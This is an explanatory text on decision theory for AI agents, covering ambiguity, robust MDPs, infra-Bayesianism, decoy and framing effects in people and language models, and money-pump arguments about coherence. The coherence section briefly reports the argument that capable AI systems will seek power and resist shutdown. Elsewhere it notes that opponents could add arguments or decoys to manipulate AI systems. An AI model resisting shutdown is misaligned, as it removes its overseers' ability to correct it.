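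### Small and large worlds

Savage described the limits of his theory with two proverbs. Someone who looks before she leaps works out everything that might happen and decides in advance what to do in each case. Someone who crosses bridges when she comes to them leaves part of this for later. His theory applies to the first kind of person, who he thought could exist only in a small world. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and thought even a picnic was too complicated to plan like this.

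In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the economist Ken Binmore uses this restriction to argue against applying SEU everywhere. In a small world, an agent can imagine every piece of evidence it might receive, ask what it would then believe, and adjust its starting probabilities until they are consistent with those beliefs. It can then update them mechanically as evidence arrives. In a large world, the agent will meet kinds of evidence it never imagined, so its starting probabilities cannot have taken them into account. Binmore concludes that rationality does not require an agent in a large world to follow Savage's axioms.

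Naudé argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications in small worlds, so worries about their goals may be less urgent. But this follows only if developers keep such systems in small worlds. A developer can give an agent probabilities over a short list of possibilities and then release it into a world that matches none of them. The agent will keep updating its probabilities and may become very confident in whichever wrong hypothesis best fits what it observes.

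Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any agent in the physical world is in this position, because the world is far more complex than the agent. They give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house are harder to predict and may change their behaviour in response to the robot. A set of distributions can describe such people without assuming more than the robot knows. This is only a partial remedy, because maxmin lets the agent leave open how likely the listed states are but does not account for events missing from the list.

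### Free information and abandoned plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because they are made once, with no new information. Suppose a maxmin agent has a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, an official says so, and the agent may then bet on red or black. Planning to bet on red amounts to choosing III, and planning to bet on black amounts to choosing IV. The agent prefers IV, so it plans to bet on black.

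The official announces that the ball is not yellow. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, which puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches, much as Buchak's cautious agent abandoned its plan.

This can lead to a sure loss. If the agent can take bet III for free or buy the ticket with its later choice for $1, it buys the ticket because it expects to end up with IV. It then switches to red and gets III minus a dollar. An agent that foresees the switch avoids this loss, but it would give up as much as 33 units of utility to avoid hearing the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at free data should be embarrassed.

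The agent could instead keep to its plan. Suppose it has to buy the ticket, at a price measured in utility. If the price is 30, it buys the ticket, because IV minus 30 is worth 36.7 and bet I is worth 33.3. It later bets on black. If the price is 40, it doesn't buy the ticket and later bets on red. It hears the same announcement about the same urn in both cases, and the only difference is whether it has already paid for the ticket. Economics teachers tell their students to ignore such sunk costs.

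Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff reply that the agent should update in whatever way preserves its plan. At a price of 30, this means discarding the distributions in which black has a probability below 1/6. Black then has a chance of at least 1/3 after the announcement, enough to keep the agent from switching. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only with the facts, and under this rule they depend on which ticket the agent bought.

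Another reply, from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, is to restrict the set itself. It must be "rectangular", meaning that it combines every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red if the ball is not yellow. An agent with such a set never wants to change its plan. But in this example the set would include a distribution in which the ball is certainly red, although the agent knows that two thirds of the balls are not. The agent would then prefer III to IV from the start, and so would no longer make Ellsberg's choice.

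A defender who keeps Ellsberg's choices therefore has to accept one of these drawbacks. Letting the earlier plan affect the later choice seems the most reasonable. The yellow ticket and the bet on black were a hedge because together they gave a known 2/3 chance of winning. Whether the hedge may still matter once yellow is impossible is the same question that divided Buchak's critics and defenders.

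Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices differently. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet may have rigged it, so avoiding unknown odds is a good habit that people carry over to experiments where nobody can cheat. On this view, an AI system should be wary of unknown odds when an opponent can influence them and otherwise use a single probability distribution. The system still needs a way to arrive at that distribution, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

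### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers have a more practical reason to use sets of distributions. They often have to estimate how a system behaves from limited data. Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. In a robust version, a set of possible distributions replaces these probabilities, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case return. That policy is guaranteed to achieve at least that return on average, but only if the true probabilities are in the set.

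Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that amounts to choosing between two buttons. One leads to a good room, which gives a reward of 1, and the other to a bad room, which gives none, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit it returns to the buttons, and a reward is worth 10% less for every step of delay. If the agent ignores its past, its best strategy is to press at random every time, for an expected return of 2.37. It is guaranteed an expected return of 4.29 if it presses at random once and remembers the result. In an ordinary Markov decision process with known probabilities, the agent would need neither memory nor randomness.

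Such policies can be hard to find. Grand-Clément shows that even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that this result does not apply when the set of possible probabilities consists of small deviations from a best estimate under one overall limit.

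The usual solution is again rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case can occur separately in each state, or for each action in each state. Standard algorithms then work with small changes, but the set may include worlds the designer could have ruled out. For example, a rectangular set cannot represent the designer's knowledge that one of the two buttons works, because treating the buttons separately adds a world in which both lead to the bad room. The guaranteed return then falls to zero.

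### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is an attempt to build a general theory of learning on sets of distributions. They designed it for agents whose hypotheses can describe some regularities in the world and leave everything else open. Such an agent maximises its worst-case expected utility.

It also has its own solution to the problem of abandoned plans. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps the utility it would have expected from yellow under each distribution in its set as a fixed bonus. If it holds the yellow ticket, the bonus is 100 × (2/3 − q). Adding the 100q expected from a bet on black gives 66.7 for every q. A bet on red gives 100 × (1 − q), which can be as low as 33.3, so the agent still bets on black. Without the ticket there is no bonus, and it bets on red. The agent therefore carries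 out its plans, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost objection still applies.

Appel and Kosoy proved a bound on such an agent's regret as it learns, where regret is the shortfall from the best return that a true model guarantees. Each of the agent's models assigns a set of distributions to every action, and the outcome may follow any distribution in the set, even one selected by an adversary. For a robust decision process with S states and A actions, played for T episodes of H steps, their algorithm's total regret grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If several models are true, the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees, so it can benefit from a favourable environment. But at least one model has to be true, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. It is not known whether an efficient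 algorithm can match its dependence on T.

The first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent is much simpler. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a choice between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of 99% or 1%. Regret in the table is relative to a player who knows everything about the world.

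| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right probability and far better than one with a badly wrong probability. Its caution led it to use the worse machine almost every time in mostly safe worlds. A Bayesian that started at even odds would be a more informative comparison, because the possible loss is so large that such an agent would probably avoid the trap too.

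In another test, one machine's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always chose the second, which guaranteed an average of 0.4, and would have done so no matter how often the first paid. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that an opponent might use early wins as bait, though they acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the permitted chances equally likely would choose the same machine. So far their agent handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing states, and its regret bounds grow in proportion to playing time.

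## Choices that change with the options and the wording

An expected-utility agent gives each option a number that depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities. Its preference between two options therefore cannot change when a third is added or when the same outcomes are described differently. Under the minimax regret rule, adding an option can change that preference. People's preferences can change in both situations. Added options can change their choices through the attraction effect and the compromise effect. Framing effects come from the wording of a choice, and preference reversals come from how an experimenter asks about it.

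### Decoys and compromises

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer, one at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. The shop then adds a third at $1.80 with a rating of 40, which is worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second. Hardly anyone will buy the third beer, but adding it tends to move buyers towards the first. This shift is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect.

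Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices like this one among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. A product's share was on average 9.2 percentage points higher with a decoy that favoured it than with no decoy, and one car went from 44% to 66%. The decoys attracted only about 2% of choices. A decoy like the beer above, which matches the favoured product's strong point and is even worse on its weak one, added about 13 points. A beer with a rating of 50 and a price between the other two added only 4. When 93 of the students made the choices again two weeks later without decoys, the favoured products' share fell only from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

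The compromise effect is the tendency of people to choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the range. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested it on 372 students. In one problem, calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair was chosen 48% of the time as the middle option and 26% of the time as an extreme one. Across five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

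A third option can change people's choices even when it is unavailable. Simonson offered students a choice between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the list also included a 10-hour battery marked as unavailable, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When the unavailable battery was a 16-hour one instead, only 40% did.

Simonson argues that people who can't decide look for a reason they could defend, such as "it beats that one on quality at the same price" or "it's a good compromise". The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected their classmates to judge their choices, which supports this explanation. The compromise effect was not reliably larger, so the explanation fits decoys better than compromises. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*,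 similarly suggest that people look for an option that clearly beats another because this simplifies the task.

Later work found that the decoy effect depends heavily on how experimenters present the products. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described both attributes, but typically not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people are nearly indifferent between the two main options and can easily see that one of them beats the decoy. Shops can meet these conditions, though they are restrictive. Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, describe a study by Doyle and colleagues in a grocery store, where one brand of baked beans had 19% of sales although it was cheaper than its rival. Its share rose to 33% when the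 store added a smaller can of the same brand at the same price, though almost nobody bought the smaller can.

### Wording and method of asking

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
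|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die: 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. Prospect theory attributes the difference to a shift in the reference point, since people avoid risk when the outcomes look like gains and seek it when they look like losses.

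One objection is that readers may not take the rows to mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which makes the certain programme look better in the first version. On his account, they also read "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die", which makes the same programme look worse in the second. The effect disappeared in his experiments when the text said "exactly". Other researchers have since found framing effects with unambiguous wording, so ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation.

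Preference reversals appear when people first choose between two gambles and then put a price on each. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) used pairs such as these:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a safe bet and a long shot were each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but demanded a higher price to sell the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. The opposite combination was much rarer, so careless answers do not explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain it away in 1979 but reproduced it with real payments.

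The usual explanation is that people asked to price a gamble in dollars start from the dollar prize and don't adjust enough for the odds. This is a problem for measuring utility. People should rank gambles the same way whether they choose between them or name the sure amount that is as good as each one, but here the two methods give opposite rankings.

### Luce's rule and regularity

Since people do not always choose the same way twice, models of their behaviour usually predict probabilities. The simplest is R. Duncan Luce's choice rule (1959). Every option i has a positive strength vᵢ, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total:

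P(i from S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ, summing over all options j in S

Under Luce's rule, people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, people choose A 60% of the time. Adding a third option, D, with strength 1 reduces A to 50% and B to 33%, but A remains one and a half times as popular as B. The ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Boltzmann choice, a common model of human behaviour in AI research, is Luce's rule with strengths that rise exponentially with utility.

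Luce's rule fails when options resemble each other. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But nobody has a new reason to stop driving, so half should still drive while the bus passengers divide between the two colours.

Random-utility models can allow for this. They assume that each person has a utility for every option, that these utilities vary between people or from day to day, and that everyone picks the available option with the highest utility. Luce's rule is one such model, with a particular kind of random variation. Others let the utilities of the two buses rise and fall together. But all of them imply regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.

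In Simonson's study, students chose between beer A, which cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and beer B, which cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. With no decoy, 31% chose A. Suppose 100 shoppers choose in the same proportions, and the shop then adds some third beer, D. A shopper can rank the three beers in six ways.

| Ranking, best first | Shoppers | Choice from A and B | Choice from A, B and D |
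|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 20 | A | A |
| A, D, B | 8 | A | A |
| D, A, B | 3 | A | D |
| B, A, D | 60 | B | B |
| B, D, A | 6 | B | B |
| D, B, A | 3 | B | D |

A's share falls from 31 to 28, because three of its buyers like D even more. Other numbers in the second column would change the size of the loss but could never produce a gain, because everyone who picks A from all three beers ranks it above B and would also have picked it from the pair. Yet when Simonson added a decoy that favoured A, A's share rose to 43%. At least 12 of the 100 shoppers would have to buy A even though they ranked B higher and could still buy it. No distribution of fixed rankings allows that, so the decoy must change how people evaluate the beers.

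### Mistakes and informative menus

These effects can be read as mistakes. Framing and preference reversals support this reading best, because the outcomes are the same in both versions and people often feel uncomfortable when they see their two answers side by side. The unavailable batteries support it too, since a battery nobody can buy does not make either of the others last longer.

Some menus, however, give the chooser information. In a story by Luce and Howard Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and he orders the salmon. The waiter then remembers that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that prepares frogs' legs probably has a skilled chef. Suppose salmon is worth 6 to him whoever cooks it, while steak is worth 10 from a good chef and 0 from a bad one. If he first thinks the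 chance of a good chef is 40%, steak has an expected utility of 4, so he prefers salmon. If hearing about the frogs' legs raises his estimate to 80%, steak has an expected utility of 8, so he prefers steak. He maximised expected utility throughout, even though his choice between salmon and steak depended on an option he would never order.

In one of Amartya Sen's examples, someone prefers accepting an acquaintance's invitation to tea over going home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person goes home, because the offer reveals something about the acquaintance. In another example, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take one if there are two, because the available options change what taking an apple means. Huber and colleagues mention similar cases from earlier work, such as a woman in a small town who won't buy a hat if the shop has a second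 one just like it.

A defender of expected utility can describe the guest's options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different outcomes. As with disappointment in the Allais paradox, this needs a limit, and a reasonable one is that the person must care about the difference after thinking about it. The guest cares about manners, but it is hard to believe that Simonson's students cared whether their battery was the middle one on a list.

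The list of beers in the decoy experiments also seems to have given the students little information, since they already had the price and quality of each beer. Huber and colleagues considered that a student might assume every listed product was popular and want to choose as others would. That could explain some of the effect, but the student would be drawing inferences about a product line that the experimenters had made up.

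### The best response to noisy valuation

In 2016 Andrew Howes, Paul Warren and colleagues proposed a third reading, in which decoys should influence an agent that cannot work out exactly what its options are worth, even if it only wants the highest expected value. Their four-step argument considers gambles, each with a chance of winning and a prize.

1. The agent estimates a gamble's value by multiplying the chance by the prize, but it does so imprecisely. Its answer is the true value plus a random error.
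2. It finds comparisons easier. It may be unsure what either gamble is worth and still see clearly which has the better chance and which has the bigger prize.
3. It knows from experience what sort of gambles to expect. The rank of a gamble among several therefore tells it something about the gamble's value.
4. The best estimate combines the imprecise calculation with the ranks, and a new option changes the ranks.

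A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in the agent's world any chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, as is any prize from $0 to $100. The agent sees only that A has the better chance and B the bigger prize. The larger of two random numbers averages two thirds of the maximum and the smaller averages one third, so both gambles have an expected value of about $22. Now suppose the agent is also offered D, which has the smallest prize and a chance between those of A and B. A is better than D on both counts, while B is better only on the prize. The largest, middle and smallest of three random numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of the maximum, so the expected value of A rises to $37.50 and that of B falls to about $19.

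| Gamble | Expected chance | Expected prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | $50 | $37.50 |
| B | 1/4 | $75 | $18.75 |
| D (decoy) | 1/2 | $25 | $12.50 |

On the ranks alone, learning that A beats D makes A look twice as good as B. The agent also calculates its own values, $24 for A and $30 for B, and its errors are large enough that it should weight calculation and ranks equally. Without the decoy D, its combined estimates are $23 for A and $26 for B, so it prefers B. With the decoy, they are $31 for A and $24 for B, so it prefers A. Over many random sets of gambles, an agent that used the ranks this way would win more than one that ignored D.

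The compromise effect follows in the same way. If C has a worse chance than B but a bigger prize, B is in the middle on both chance and prize. B then has an expected value of 1/2 × $50 = $25, compared with 3/4 × $25 = $18.75 for A and 1/4 × $75 = $18.75 for C.

The argument explains why Frederick, Lee and Baskin found no decoy effect with drinks and photographs, where comparisons are less certain. It also implies that the effect should shrink as the agent's calculations improve, because an agent that can compute values exactly learns nothing from a decoy.

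But the calculation assumes that D is as random as the others. A seller who wants to promote A can always make a slightly worse copy of it, so A's superiority to the copy is no evidence that A is good. The experimenters designed their decoys this way. The students may have applied a habit that usually works to a situation where it does not, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested Ellsberg's subjects did. Sellers could exploit the same habit in a shopping agent. The argument also does not explain framing or preference reversals, because neither adds an option to compare.

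### Building context into the model

Whether or not context effects are reasonable, a system that has to predict human choices needs to represent them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, present a neural network that does so. As in Boltzmann choice, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility, but the utility of option j now depends on the whole set S:

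uⱼ(S) = vⱼ + Σₖ vⱼ(k) + Σₖₗ vⱼ(k, l) + …

Here vⱼ is option j's own value, vⱼ(k) is the change in that value when option k is present, and vⱼ(k, l) is the further change when k and l are both present. The term vⱼ(k) is positive when k is a decoy that favours j and negative when k is a similar option that takes j's buyers. The compromise effect is a positive vⱼ(k, l), where k and l are the extremes on either side of j.

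With no decoy, Simonson's cheaper beer has a 31% share, which corresponds to a utility of ln(31/69) = −0.80 relative to the other beer. With the decoy, its share is 43%, which corresponds to ln(43/57) = −0.28 if nobody buys the decoy. The decoy has therefore raised the cheaper beer's relative utility by 0.52, which no random-utility model could represent.

The number of possible terms doubles with each additional option, so estimating them one by one soon becomes impractical. In the basic version of DeepHalo, each layer averages information from all the options and uses it to adjust every option's representation. The first layer covers the influence of single options and each further layer adds one more order of interaction, so the modeller can limit how complicated the effects are by choosing the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on invented market shares for soft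 drinks. Coke and 7-Up sell equally well when only those two are available, but adding Pepsi changes the shares to 49% for Pepsi, 1% for Coke and 50% for 7-Up. The trained network correctly showed that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's.

They also tested DeepHalo on real data, including how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to the shops. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the choice people actually made, so lower is better. On new data, a standard model that obeys Luce's rule scored 1.726, a model that included only the influence of single options scored 1.569, and DeepHalo scored 1.526. The typical probability of the actual choice therefore rose from about 18% to 22%, and most of the improvement came from the simplest context terms. These results don't show that decoys affect travellers, because two similar ways of travelling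 can also break Luce's rule, as the red and blue buses do. With enough terms the formula fits any pattern of choices, so it can describe context effects but can't be used to decide which ones a designer should respect.

### Context effects in AI systems

Changes in the available options can also affect automated reasoning. Kampik and Nieves studied abstract argumentation, in which a program receives a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and works out which to accept. If there are only two arguments, a and b, and a attacks b, the program accepts a. If another agent then adds an argument c that attacks a and is attacked by b, the attacks form a circle, and under many standard methods the program accepts nothing. An opponent could therefore add c to stop the program from accepting a, even though the program rejects c too. Kampik and Nieves suggest that AI systems could be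 required to be unaffected by such additions, though not in every application.

Language models that make purchases respond strongly to wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which a model chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They varied whether cues in the description of the purchase suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use. Every trial offered only two options, so the experiment tested wording and did not include decoys. The 12 models were four sizes of Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.4.

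All 12 models chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a treat after a small reward, rather than as an ordinary purchase, increased premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account increased them by 36%. Sun and colleagues also tested the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models by putting eight example purchases before a question with no cue of its own. The examples concerned other products and did not show anyone's choice. Even so, the models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical cues and 74% when all eight had pleasure cues.

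Larger models did not reliably react less. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 reacted about three times as much as the smallest, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted more than the largest Qwen 3. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason before they answered did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. This counts against limited computation as the cause of these effects, because more computation should then have reduced them.

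Much of this may be reasonable, because the cues give information about the buyer. Someone who mentions a treat probably wants the better jam, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring users' preferences. Responding to the gift card is harder to defend, since the buyer kept any unspent balance in both versions and a dollar saved was worth about the same. The gift card had the smallest effect of the five kinds of cue, which fits the idea that the models respond partly to information, but the effect was not zero.

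Even where models choose as people do, they may not do so for the same reasons. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that a pleasure cue makes people care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. They therefore warn against using language models as substitutes for human subjects. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built AI copies of individual people from each person's answers to over 500 questions, and found that the copies' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with the people's own. They also found that the copies were too rational, among other distortions.

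Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the effect of the option set directly. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The model had to identify what a customer wanted or what a news story was about. For each text, the researchers took the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, added a third option, and measured how the odds between the first two changed. Under Luce's rule, those odds should stay the same.

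In texts where both answers were plausible, every kind of added option changed the odds between them. Even an unrelated topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed these odds by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. A paraphrase of the wrong answer changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. These figures exclude random variation between identical calls. With 255 options, the factor was between 2 and 3.

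Adding an option similar to the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's probability, which does not resemble a decoy effect. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's rule it would have fallen to about 49%, so breaking the rule was an advantage here.

Of two smaller models tested for comparison, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which read all the options in its prompt, was less stable than Jev, with typical changes by a factor of 2 to 3. The other, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and so nearly obeyed Luce's rule. But when the number of options for difficult texts rose from two to 255, with most of the added options unrelated to the task, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.8%, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Rajput and colleagues also made Jev almost independent of the option set by asking a separate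 yes-or-no question about each option, but this lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. A developer who wants to compare probabilities across different lists may accept that loss, but one who only needs the right answer from a given list would do better to let the model compare the options.

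## Incomplete preferences and the argument from exploitation

An agent that chooses inconsistently can lose money. A seller can use a well-placed decoy to get a shopping agent to buy something it would otherwise have refused. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it already had, and then do so again. Some AI researchers have concluded from such cases that capable AI systems will come to act as expected-utility maximisers, whether or not anyone designs them that way.

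### The coherence argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gave the example of a chess program that also has to play checkers. Each time it acts, it must choose between the games, so it needs a way to weight them. Omohundro claimed that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Exploitation would presumably matter to an AI system because it would lose things it wants.

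The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this reasoning. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
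3. Such systems will therefore act like expected-utility maximisers.

People who accept the conclusion often go on to argue that these systems will seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

### A money pump in numbers

Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a story about a corrupt dean. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer you an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C because an extra $500 is not worth a drop of one rank, but you prefer C to A because an extra $1,000 is worth a drop of two. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

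| Trade | Why you accept | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| C for B | higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

You now have the contract you started with and $60 less.

You might avoid this by seeing the third trade coming and refusing the first. But Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to settle on contract A for $20. If you refuse, he offers you B. If you refuse both, you can choose between C and A for free. You know you would choose C at the end, so at the second stage you would accept B. Your first choice is therefore between B and A minus $20, and you pay the $20, even though you could have had A for free by refusing the first two offers and then choosing A over C.

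A resolute agent, of the kind McClennen defended, could plan to do that, but it would then have to take A at the last stage while preferring C. Gustafsson rules out such plans by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Even without that assumption, circular preferences are hard to defend, since the agent can avoid the loss only by acting against one of those preferences.

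### Preferential gaps

Preferences can be incomplete without being circular. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, or she may be unable to compare them. Thornley's test is to add a dollar to the egg. If she is indifferent, the dollar will make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. She may have to pick one of the two anyway, but picking arbitrarily does not make her indifferent.

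Completeness matters a great deal to the coherence argument because an agent with a preferential gap cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley examined the theorems cited for the first premise and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern an agent's probabilities and place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics about dominated policies, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also found that Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation, and that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

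Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against preferential gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it. The woman owns the egg (A). Someone offers to trade her the album (B) for it, and she may accept, since she does not prefer the egg. He then offers her the egg minus a dollar (A−) for the album. She may accept this too, because losing a dollar does not make her prefer the album. She ends up with A− when she could have kept A, even though she knew about both offers in advance.

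This pump doesn't force her to lose anything, because she could refuse either trade without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson thinks it is bad enough that her preferences allow the loss. Someone who had always owned the album could reasonably swap it for the egg minus a dollar. If only her remaining options matter, the woman who gave up the egg can reasonably do the same.

Thornley answers that the woman can follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she therefore keeps the album. The policy lets the past affect her choice, as McClennen's resolute agents do, but it is less demanding. A resolute agent sometimes has to take an option it likes less than another available option, whereas the woman only has to choose between options when she prefers neither. The objection to resolute choice therefore has much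 less force here.

### Petersen's choice rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule. He adapted it from a rule in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than another available one, then every option exactly as good as one it has discarded. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds that the agent must not follow a plan that, at an earlier point, was worse than another acceptable plan.

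The woman with the egg can choose among three plans: keep the egg, swap it for the album and stop, or make both swaps. The last plan is worse than the first, so she discards it. She may follow either of the others, and if she takes the album, she refuses the second swap.

Suppose the second offer is the egg plus a dollar. A woman who traded only for things she strictly preferred would refuse the album and never get the extra dollar. Under Petersen's rule, keeping the egg is worse than making both swaps, so she trades the egg for the album and ends up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar.

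Petersen proved that agents following the rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain that they could have foreseen. This holds even when they are uncertain about the world, provided their preferences contain no cycles. They must also know what choices they might face, but even an agent with complete preferences can regret a trade when a better offer turns up unexpectedly.

Unexpected offers raise another difficulty. If the woman swaps the egg for the album and a stranger then offers her the egg minus a dollar, the extended rule makes her refuse, and from then on she acts as if she preferred the album. After years of such offers, she might act as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and proved that it is limited when the options fall into separate classes, with every pair comparable inside a class and no pair comparable across classes. The agent then always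 remains free to choose arbitrarily between the best members of different classes.

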